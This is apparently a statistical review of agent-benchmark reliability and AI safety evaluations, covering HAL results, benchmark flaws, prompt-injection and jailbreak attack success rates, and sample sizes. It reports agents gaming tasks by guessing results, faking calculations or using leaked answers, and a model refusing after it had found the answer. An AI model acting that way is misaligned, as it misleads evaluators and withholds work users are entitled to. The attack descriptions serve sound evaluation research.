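Developers can also lower an agent's cost by searching for prompts that are short as well as accurate. Kapoor and colleagues did this for a question-answering agent. Compared with a standard method that optimises accuracy alone, their search cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. A table that lists only accuracy would not show these savings.

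### Published scores that did not reproduce

The five HumanEval runs also served as a check on the scores that the agents' developers had published.

| Agent | Published | Mean of five reruns | Highest rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 94.4% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 83.8% | 80.4% | 83.5% |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-3.5) | 95.1% | 88.9% | 91.5% |
| LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5) | 89.6% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
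| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 82.9% | 80.2% | 82.9% |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 91.0% | 87.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 alone (LDB's baseline) | 75.0% | 89.6% | 90.9% |

For four of the six agents, the published score is higher than all five reruns. If each published score were just another run of the same agent, it would have a one in six chance of being the highest of the six scores, and the chance of this happening for four or more agents would be less than 1%. Changes to the underlying models since publication don't explain the shortfall, because reruns with versions from June 2023 mostly scored even lower.

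Kapoor and colleagues traced several of the gaps to specific causes. The LATS evaluation checked some solutions against only part of the hidden tests, which added about 3 points to its score. It also left out four problems, three of which lack the example tests that LATS needs. Reflexion left out the same three without reporting it, while LDB supplied its own example tests for them, so the three papers used slightly different versions of the benchmark. The LDB version labelled as using Reflexion with GPT-3.5 in fact started from programs that GPT-4 had written.

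The largest error was in the published baseline score for GPT-4 alone, which was far too low. LDB, with GPT-4 as the writer and GPT-3.5 as the debugger, beat that baseline by 14.6 points in the published figures but by 1.4 points in the reruns. LDB's own score rose slightly in the reruns, so an auditor who reran only LDB would have missed the error.

On WebArena, limits on posting affected some agents more than others. The benchmark has 812 tasks on copies of real websites, including a copy of Reddit that limits how often a user can post. An agent that gets several posting tasks in a row will fail the later ones however skilled it is. The limits affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks for STeP, then the top agent, but only 2 for the agent that WebArena's creators had tested.

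STeP's logs contained errors in the other direction too. In one case the site refused a post, the agent correctly concluded that it could not finish the task, and the grader recorded a success. STeP's developers had also removed eight tasks from the benchmark. Rerunning STeP in the same order with the same grader would reproduce most of these errors.

STeP scored 35.8% on WebArena, more than ten points ahead of the next agent, partly because its developers had written routines for the benchmark's specific tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, it adds "/user/" and the name to the site's address. This works, but it would fail if the site changed its addresses. STeP's lead on the benchmark is therefore little evidence of how well it would do on unfamiliar websites.

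Kapoor and colleagues blame many of these discrepancies on missing standards more than on careless developers. HumanEval was designed for models that write code once, so each agent team had to adapt it in its own way.

### One setup for many agents

Kapoor and colleagues built HAL to supply such a standard. It runs any agent on nine benchmarks and records every model call and its price. They tested nine models in 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold.

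Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study, was on the Pareto frontier of cost and accuracy in only one of the nine benchmarks. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model, was on the frontier in seven benchmarks, but an agent can reach the frontier just by being very cheap. On SciCode, Gemini reached it by solving one problem out of 65 for 12 cents.

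The frontier also moves when prices change, and the price of o3 has fallen by 80% since its release. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on when cost was measured in dollars, and in three when cost was measured in tokens.

Their best-known example of a cost gap comes from Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, about nine times as much. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so it helps to compare all four combinations.

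| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3%, $171 | 32.0%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |

With either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, the Browser-Use scaffold costs four to six times as much as SeeAct. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 5.6 points with SeeAct but trails it by 8.0 points with Browser-Use. This reversal is about 2.4 standard errors, even before pairing the results by task. All four Claude settings did better with Browser-Use, and four of the five OpenAI settings did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard with only one of these scaffolds would have shown a difference between the models, but not that it depended on the scaffold.

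The effect was even larger on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a subset of 50 tasks. The researchers compared SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for editing code, with a general scaffold they built for many benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Agent | General scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% |
| o4-mini (low reasoning effort) | 54% | 6% |
| o3 | 46% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini score the same on one of the two scaffolds, SWE-Agent and a general one, and 36 points apart on the other. With the general scaffold, o3 solved none of the 50 tasks at a cost of $586, but it solved 23 of them with SWE-Agent. The zero reflects a poor match between model and scaffold rather than an inability to fix bugs. SWE-Agent did better for 11 of the 12 model settings, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its advantage.

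Even under a shared setup, someone has to choose the scaffold, and in both examples that choice decided which model looked better.

### What the logs revealed

A final score doesn't show how the agent reached it. HAL used a language model to flag specific behaviour, such as guessing or repeated tool errors, in the records of four benchmarks. It checked samples of three types of flag by hand and found that 87%, 94% and 100% were correct. It did not measure how many cases the language model missed, so the true number may be higher.

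The most serious problem found was a leak of test tasks in a scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks. The scaffold, which came from the benchmark's official code, showed the model a few worked examples before each task, and some of those examples were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and they discarded all the results. Repeating the runs would not have exposed the leak, because every run would have had it and the scores would have looked stable.

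Agents also took shortcuts. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can rerun the code of published papers, some agents guessed the results from general knowledge or typed plausible numbers into the code. On SciCode, one agent returned a table of zeros instead of doing the calculation. Like the flight-delay programs that broke the rules, such answers can earn credit without demonstrating the skill being tested.

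On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents came across a benchmark answer online in eight cases. The three cases the researchers describe are milder than cheating. One agent carried on without the answer, another looked for confirmation, and the third decided not to use it.

Other flaws lowered scores. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should return an empty answer rather than guess if they can't find the information. Claude Opus 4.1 followed this instruction so strictly that it sometimes declined to answer after finding the right information. It scored 7.3%, against 38.8% for o3. The scaffold also had its own way of declining, which the grader marked as a wrong answer. Part of the 31-point gap therefore comes from how each model treated an instruction rather than how well it searched the web.

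Agents also ran into obstacles that had nothing to do with their abilities, such as crashing browsers and missing files. On three benchmarks, around 40% or more of the failed tasks involved at least one such obstacle. When Kapoor and colleagues controlled for the model, the task and other behaviour, encountering an obstacle was associated with 45% lower odds of success. The agents might still have failed those tasks without it, because removing one obstacle might only have exposed another.

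### Models that change behind the same name

Most researchers reach a model through an endpoint, an address on a company's servers where their program sends requests. The company can change the model behind an endpoint without changing the endpoint's name. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint to a new version of the model the day it came out. Anyone who tested one scaffold before the switch and another after it would have unknowingly run them on different versions of the model.

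OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, could by default send one request to a copy of a model stored with 4-bit numbers and the next to a more precise 8-bit copy. Random switching between copies adds noise that will average out over more runs, but an agent that happens to get mostly 4-bit copies has a systematic disadvantage that more runs may not remove.

Kapoor and colleagues describe other failures that are easy to mistake for a lack of skill. When a provider refuses a request because the user has sent too many, some agents stop without reporting an error, and the grader marks the task as failed. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not accept a setting that many scaffolds relied on, so someone had to rewrite those scaffolds before they could run the new models.

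Running A and B alternately over the same days protects against some of these problems, since any change then affects both. If ten runs of B come a month after ten runs of A, a change in between can look like a difference between A and B, however small the standard errors are. Fixing the exact model version and recording which host answered each request also help.

### How much HAL itself can show

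HAL was expensive to run, which limited its precision. The table gives the number of tasks in each benchmark, the average cost of a run, and the standard error of a single score near 50%, where the error is largest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average cost of a run | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | $120 | 8.7 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $109 | 7.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $326 | 7.1 points |
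| τ-bench Airline | 50 | $49 | 7.1 points |
| SciCode | 65 | $203 | 6.2 points |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | $13 | 5.0 points |
| GAIA | 165 | $368 | 3.9 points |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $452 | 2.9 points |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $79 | 2.9 points |

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that most results rest on a single run, and their totals confirm it. The detailed results list 184 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Running each once would take 21,620 attempts, and they report 21,730. The extra 110 attempts are enough for only about two more runs in the whole project.

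A 48-point gap between scaffolds is far outside the noise even with 50 tasks, and a ninefold difference in cost doesn't depend on a few lucky successes. The order of the best agents is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, four agents tied at 54%, with costs from $259 to $1,790. The tenth-ranked agent scored 46%, which is only four tasks fewer and well within noise. The reported costs for SWE-Agent are also too high because the calculation ignored providers' discounts for repeated text.

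The costliest model, Claude Opus 4.1, was on the frontier in only one benchmark, but a few more solved tasks would have changed that. The agent with the highest score is always on the frontier, whatever it costs. Opus tied for the top score on SWE-bench Verified Mini and was one task behind the top score on τ-bench and one problem behind on SciCode. Solving two more tasks on each would have put it on the frontier in four benchmarks instead of one. The broader point still holds, because Opus would then have solved only one or two more tasks than agents that cost a fraction as much.

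The claim about reasoning effort is weaker still. Some models can be set to spend more tokens on reasoning before they act, and the researchers compared a higher and a lower setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract goes further and lists "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" among its surprising insights.

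In the detailed results, accuracy rose in 15 comparisons, stayed the same in 4 and fell in 17, which is less than half of the 36. If reasoning effort had no effect, the 32 comparisons that weren't ties would split about evenly, and accuracy would fail to improve in about 20 of the 36, close to the observed 21. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 15 would occur 86% of the time by chance.

So the count doesn't show that more reasoning lowers scores, but it is evidence against a consistent benefit. A true gain of 5 points everywhere would have raised scores in roughly three-quarters or more of the comparisons. The average change was a rise of 0.4 points.

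The count also gives every change equal weight, although the changes ranged from a drop of 22 points to a rise of 27. The drop, for Claude Opus 4.1 on τ-bench, is 2.3 standard errors on 50 tasks, which is unremarkable for the largest drop among 36 comparisons. The rise, for o4-mini on USACO, is 7 standard errors on 307 problems. The meaning of "high" also varied between models. For Anthropic's models it meant up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI does not publish the figure for its models.

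### Flaws in the benchmarks

HAL standardised how agents run but kept each benchmark's tasks and grading rules, including their mistakes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main questions are whether solving a task requires the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and whether the grader's verdict matches whether the agent actually succeeded.

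Zhu and colleagues found problems in widely used benchmarks. The tests in SWE-bench Verified miss some incorrect fixes. In τ-bench, the grader accepts empty responses on some tasks. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because some customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid. The correct result on those tasks is an unchanged database, which an agent can produce by not acting. The researchers estimate that such flaws can make scores wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

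Kapoor and colleagues used the original τ-bench and note that a newer version fixes several known problems. Of the 14 model settings they report for the airline tasks, 9 scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing. GPT-5 scored 30%. An agent that changes a booking it should have left alone fails a task that a do-nothing agent passes, so a low score may reflect unnecessary changes as much as poor skill. A single run of a do-nothing agent would reveal this problem, which repeat runs of the tested models would not.

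### How the leaderboard has changed

The online version of Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard now covers 26,597 attempts. The team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the site is no longer a guide to the best current agents. It is still useful for checking the paper, because some agents now have different scores under the same names.

| Agent | Paper (2025) | Online leaderboard |
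|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on USACO | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| o4-mini, high effort, on USACO | 58.0% | 64.8% |
| o4-mini, low effort, on USACO | 30.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini | 54.0% | 68.0% |

The 22-point rise for o4-mini at low effort is nearly six standard errors, so something about the setup probably changed. The rise also reduces the paper's largest effect of reasoning from 27 points to 12. A 12-point effect is still about three standard errors, so more reasoning does seem to help o4-mini on these problems.

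Luck may have contributed more to the rise in Claude Opus 4.1's score. Two runs of the same agent on 50 tasks can easily differ by 7 points, and a 14-point difference would be unusual but possible. The leaderboard is designed to show each agent's best run, so additional runs can raise a score but not lower it.

New scaffolds have also changed the rankings. On τ-bench's airline tasks, o4-mini at high effort scored 18% for $21 with the general scaffold. It now scores 56% for $11 and is tied for first place, using a scaffold that calls the benchmark's tools directly.

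Princeton University reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the team's earlier scaffold. With the new scaffold, the automatic grader gave it 77.8%. After people checked the answers by hand and corrected the grader's mistakes, the score rose to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. That 17.7-point increase is larger than the agent's 15.6-point lead over the next agent under automatic grading. The leaderboard lists only automatic scores for the second and third agents, 62.2% and 51.1%, so readers can't tell from it how far behind they would be if their answers were also checked by hand.

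## What counts as a safety difference, and how many trials it needs

Attack success rates, like coding scores, vary between runs and depend on setup and grading. They are also harder to compare than coding scores because the failures are often rare. Between releases, a coding agent's score might rise from 50% to 55%, while the share of injected instructions a model obeys might fall from 1% to 0.5%. On AgentDojo's 629 cases, that is a drop from about six failures to three.

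A single safety failure can also do lasting harm. A user can retry a task that a coding agent failed, but an agent can't take back a security code it has sent to an attacker. The benefit of a lower attack success rate therefore depends on how often the agent is attacked. Suppose each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding against the old model and a 0.5% chance against the new one. Over 50 emails, the chance of at least one success falls from 39% to 22%. Over 1,000 emails, that chance is above 99% for both models, although the average number of successes still falls from ten to five.

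The rate depends on the test setup as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a different attack procedure or scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same. For *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first to each model alone and then to the same model inside each of five scaffolds for scientific work. Putting GPT-5.5 in a scaffold called CACTUS raised the success rate of an adaptive attack, which rewords a request in response to the model's answers, from 2% to 60%. When the requests were simply put in the past tense, the same scaffold lowered the rate from 26% to 16%. That fall is only five requests and could be chance, but a team that tested only past-tense requests would have seen no sign that the scaffold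 made the model less safe.

### The average rate and the chance of any failure

An attack success rate can be the share of all attempts that succeed or, like pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, the second measure is 1 − (1 − p)^k for that case. The two measures can rank models differently when one model's failures all occur in a few cases.

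Suppose model A always obeys the attacker on 2 of 100 cases and never on the other 98, while model B obeys 1% of the time on every case.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 2% | 1% |
| At least one success in 10 tries | 2% | 9.6% |
| At least one success in 50 tries | 2% | 39.5% |

Model B is safer against an attacker who gets one try, but model A is safer if the attacker gets three or more. A claim that one model is safer therefore has to state the number of tries.

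Real agents show the same effect. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that deal with a simulated user while an attacker plants instructions in emails, notes or tools. The table gives failure rates for nine models over five runs per task, calculated from the share of runs in which the agents stayed safe.

| Tasks | Fails in a single run | Fails at least once in five |
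|---|---|---|
| Misuse of computing resources | 41.6% | 60.1% |
| Poisoned emails | 48.5% | 57.1% |
| All 35 tasks | 27.8% | 40.4% |

Poisoned emails are more dangerous than the resource tasks on a single run, but less dangerous over five runs. If every task had the same 27.8% chance of failure per run, about 80% of tasks would fail at least once in five runs. The actual figure is half that, because agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

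The choice of measure also affects how much a scaffold appears to reduce safety. Lee and colleagues sampled three responses to each request in their non-adaptive tests. In their main results, they count a request as a failure if any of the three responses was harmful, and in an appendix they report the average over the three runs.

| Setting | Average, model alone → with scaffold | Any of three, model alone → with scaffold |
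|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with DrugAgent, direct request | 1.3% → 50.0% | 2% → 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna with STELLA, past tense | 26.7% → 22.7% | 36% → 40% |

DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 much less safe by both measures, with a drop of 48.7 points on one and 70 on the other. The smaller drop is about 15 standard errors, counting only variation between runs. Whether STELLA increased or decreased safety depends on the measure.

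Both changes in the STELLA reversal are within noise. The average fell by about one standard error, and the other measure rose by two requests out of 50. The two measures move in opposite directions in 6 of the study's 60 non-adaptive comparisons, and in all six both changes are 4 points or less. The larger losses appear under both measures, so the choice of measure affects only their size.

Readers usually can't convert between per-prompt and per-response rates. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted harmful results on 4 prompts. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

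### How many attempts it takes to detect a halving

Suppose an old model fails on a share p₁ of attempts and a new one on a share p₂, with *n* independent attempts each. A single attempt that fails with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n).

As with capability scores, a two-sided 5% test has 80% power if the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

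n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the variances add up to 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, a ratio of 595. Multiplying this ratio by the first factor, which is 7.85 before rounding, gives about 4,670 attempts for each model.

| Halving | Attempts per model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 55 |
| 10% to 5% | 432 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 |
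| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 |

When failures are rare, the variance is almost equal to the rate, and the formula for detecting a halving simplifies to about 47/p₁. The test therefore has to be large enough for the old model to fail about 47 times, and attempts on which neither model fails add almost no information.

Running AgentDojo eight times with each model would give enough attempts to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. But the result would apply only to the benchmark's cases and their 27 attacker goals.

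Testing both models on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. About 1,560 are enough in the best case, where the new model fails only on cases that the old one also fails. If the two models fail on unrelated cases, using the same cases barely reduces the number.

Kaur calculated that the power of eight widely used evaluation suites to detect the same halving, from 1% to 0.5%, ranged from 15% to 59%.

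| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

These figures match a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and needs 3,679 attempts per model for 80% power. With a two-sided test, the power of the largest suite drops to about 47%. The suites consist of chatbot prompts rather than agent tasks, and they don't all measure attacks. XSTest counts needless refusals of safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. The table therefore shows only what a test of each size could detect at an assumed failure rate. At 8%, half the suites are large enough.

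With 520 prompts, an old model that fails 1% of the time fails about five times. Even a new model with no failures would not be significantly better, because if the two models were equally safe, all five failures would come from the same model about 6% of the time. If the new model had no failures, the old one would need at least six to bring that probability below 5%.

A small test can also make a change look like a loss of safety. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models trained on their own output, describes a safety test that had 80% power to detect a change of about 11 points, when the observed change was about 10 points. *Phantom Gains* rightly draws no conclusion about whether the training weakened safety, but it goes too far in concluding that any change must be smaller than about 11 points. A limit on the true change has to come from the confidence interval around the observed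 change, not from the smallest change the test had enough power to detect.

### What zero failures shows

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that screens requests before they reach a model. The guard blocked all 320 requests that used FlipAttack, which scrambles the characters of a harmful request. The researchers warn that this 0.0% attack success rate is no guarantee.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Choi and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is two-sided and gives a somewhat higher upper bound.

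| Attempts, no failures | One-sided 95% bound | Upper end of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 176 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 320 | 0.93% | 1.2% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.73% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.18% |

A result of 0 out of 320 is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 85. Choi and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds but don't count this as 960 attempts, because the guard judged the same requests each time. Related prompts, like related coding tasks, also count for less than independent ones. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, are worth about 274 independent prompts.

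The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The same guard that stopped every FlipAttack request let through 22.3% of requests that used persuasion instead.

Kaur nevertheless argues against dismissing clean results. For example, a test of 520 prompts has a 0.5% chance of finding no failures if the model fails on 1% of prompts, and a 7.4% chance if it fails on 0.5% of them. A clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely at the lower failure rate, so a reader who thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 14 to 1. The next table applies the same calculation to rarer failures.

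| Rates compared (520 prompts) | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

When failures are very rare, almost any test of this size finds none, so a clean result is weak evidence. For a clean result to favour a failure rate of p/2 over p by 10 to 1, the test needs about 4.6/p prompts, which is 458 when p is 1% but about 46,000 when p is 0.01%. Kaur calculates that with a budget of at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't favour p/2 over p by even 2 to 1 if p is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

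Kaur also notes that at a 1% rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 trials, so one failure is still fewer than expected.

These suites have low power even though zero failures in 520 prompts would be strong evidence of a low failure rate, because a team usually won't get that result. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% will fail at least once in about 93% of 520-prompt runs, and a typical result of two or three failures doesn't distinguish it from a model with a rate of 1%.

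Better attacks can provide more evidence than more prompts. Suppose an expert's attack campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence if it had to separate break rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign would instead break the safe model 85% of the time, its failure would favour safety by only 1.5 to 1. These rates are invented, and to measure real ones, a team would have to test the campaign on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe. A campaign of a hundred linked prompts counts as one attempt.

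### Whether two attack success rates measure the same thing

All these calculations assume that both rates measure the same kind of failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons often fail this requirement. They require that the two rates measure comparable quantities, which rules out comparing one try with many, and that each rate measure its quantity accurately.

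One published comparison tested two ways to get harmful answers from Meta's Llama 2. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, had a success rate of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which varies settings such as temperature, had a success rate of 89%. But GCG got one response per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and was scored on the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

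Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. The average success rate per response stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Plain retrying is a strong baseline, as it is with coding agents. In another test, they sent 160 plain requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised attacks had a published rate of 88% on this model, although a different judge scored it.

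The 160 requests were a poor measure of harm. One was about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers considered only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. A model gets a worse safety score even for answering acceptable requests.

Errors by the judge can also create a difference between equally safe models. If the true rate is α, the expected measured rate is

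TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it mistakes for successes. In one example, attacks succeed half the time against two models, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one model, and 90% and 30% on the other.

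False alarms matter even more when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls from 1.89% to 1.45%, and detecting the change takes about 13,000 attempts instead of the 4,670 needed with an error-free judge. If the new model's answering style also raises the false-alarm rate to 1.5%, its measured rate is 1.94%, and the safer model looks slightly worse.

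Judges are often too inconsistent to measure such small differences reliably. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses 5% as a typical share of verdicts that change when a Claude or Gemini judge rates the same item again. Not all of these changes are false alarms, and most may involve borderline answers, but 5% is still five times the rate in the example. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that the choice of judge, grading instructions and score scale caused more variation in safety estimates than the choice of prompts.

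A judge can do much better when its task is simple. Choi and colleagues had a second model repeat the judgments on an agent benchmark where the judge only had to recognise refusals, and no system's attack success rate changed by more than 0.3 points. On a chatbot benchmark, where an unguarded model sometimes replied in scrambled text, switching judges raised that model's attack success rate by 10.4 points.

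Chouldechova and colleagues show that many published comparisons are unsound, but they don't rule out sound ones. A comparison of two models can still be valid if both face the same attacks with the same number of tries, and people have checked the judge's errors on each model separately. Kaur's sample sizes then show how large the test has to be. If those conditions aren't met, a large sample gives a precise estimate of a difference that may have nothing to do with safety.

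### What repeat runs of safety tests have found

A single response is a fairly good guide to how a model usually answers a request. *The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 study of refusals, found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, and that the majority of three responses matched it 95% of the time. But a majority verdict hides occasional failures. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 4 times out of 20 counts as safe, although an attacker with ten tries would succeed about 89% of the time.

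Agents' overall safety scores can be fairly stable. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test attacks hidden in "skills", which are packages of instructions and files that people add to an agent. They ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 three times on 60 cases, and the attacks succeeded on 25, 25 and 29 of them, an average of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

The researchers also report that in 27 of the 30 risk categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one case across the three runs. This is weak evidence of stability, because each category has only two cases. If every attack had the same 43.9% chance of success on every run, about 22 categories would vary by no more than one case. Stronger evidence is that 16 categories had exactly the same count in all three runs, compared with about five expected under the same assumption.

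Results for the six broader risk domains, with ten cases each, were less steady.

| Risk domain | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromised software | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted or leaked output | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit records | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Poisoned knowledge sources | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The first two runs had the same total, but at least 12 of the 60 cases changed outcome between them. Output attacks were the least successful kind in the first run and the second most successful in the next. A developer who used one run to decide what to fix could easily have chosen the wrong weakness.

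Some results also varied widely across Lee and colleagues' three runs. GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent gave harmful answers to 50%, 30% and 26% of past-tense requests. This was the most variable of 72 combinations, but all three runs were far above the 8% average for GPT-5.2 alone. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per system because of its cost. The rise from 1 successful request to 30 with GPT-5.5 and CACTUS is too large to be chance, but the rise from 1 to 4 with GPT-6-Luna and DrugAgent could easily be noise.

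Jin and colleagues also tested a defence that gives Codex extra safety instructions. Attacks succeeded on 18 of the 60 cases with the defence, compared with 25 in the first run without it. The agent also fully completed fewer tasks, 15 instead of 20. They ran the defended agent only once, and its 18 successful attacks were 8.3 fewer than the average of the three undefended runs, a difference of about 3.1 standard errors. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, the threshold for significance is 4.3 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The defence may well work, but four runs are too few to establish that.

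## Whether safety rankings hold when the benchmark, the models or the wording change

A safety ranking is repeatable if rerunning the same test puts the models in the same order. It is robust if the order also stays the same under reasonable changes to the test, such as a different benchmark, wording or judge. Extra runs of the same test can show that a ranking is repeatable but not that it is robust. A ranking must be both to support the claim "model A is safer than model B", because that claim covers more than one version of one test.

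### A score that repeats perfectly and means nothing

R-Judge is a benchmark that shows a model records of agents at work, called traces, and asks whether each is safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe traces that the model flags). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would score by always answering "unsafe". R-Judge labels 301 of its 571 traces unsafe, a share π of 52.7%. The program's recall is 1 and its precision is π, so

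F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.690.

The program gets exactly this score on every run without reading any traces. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than the program, between 0.30 and 0.57. Similarly, an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

Real models can also have similar F1 scores but differ greatly in how often they wrongly flag harmless traces. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flags 3% of them and has an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flags 96%, and its other published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. The two models differ clearly in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of harmless and unsafe traces that a model gets right. O3-mini gets 0.76, Llama-3.1-8B gets 0.52, and the always-unsafe program gets 0.50.

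Claude 3 Haiku's balanced accuracy of 0.51 is within noise of the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it is doubtful that the model can tell safe traces from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues say that all five models below the baseline can.

### Three rankings of the same 18 models

Wang and colleagues used the official code of four benchmarks to test up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent checks whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the results of its tools. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers the 18 models with results on all three of the other benchmarks, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The table shows four of these models, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The R-Judge score is the share of harmless traces that the model judged harmless.

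| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
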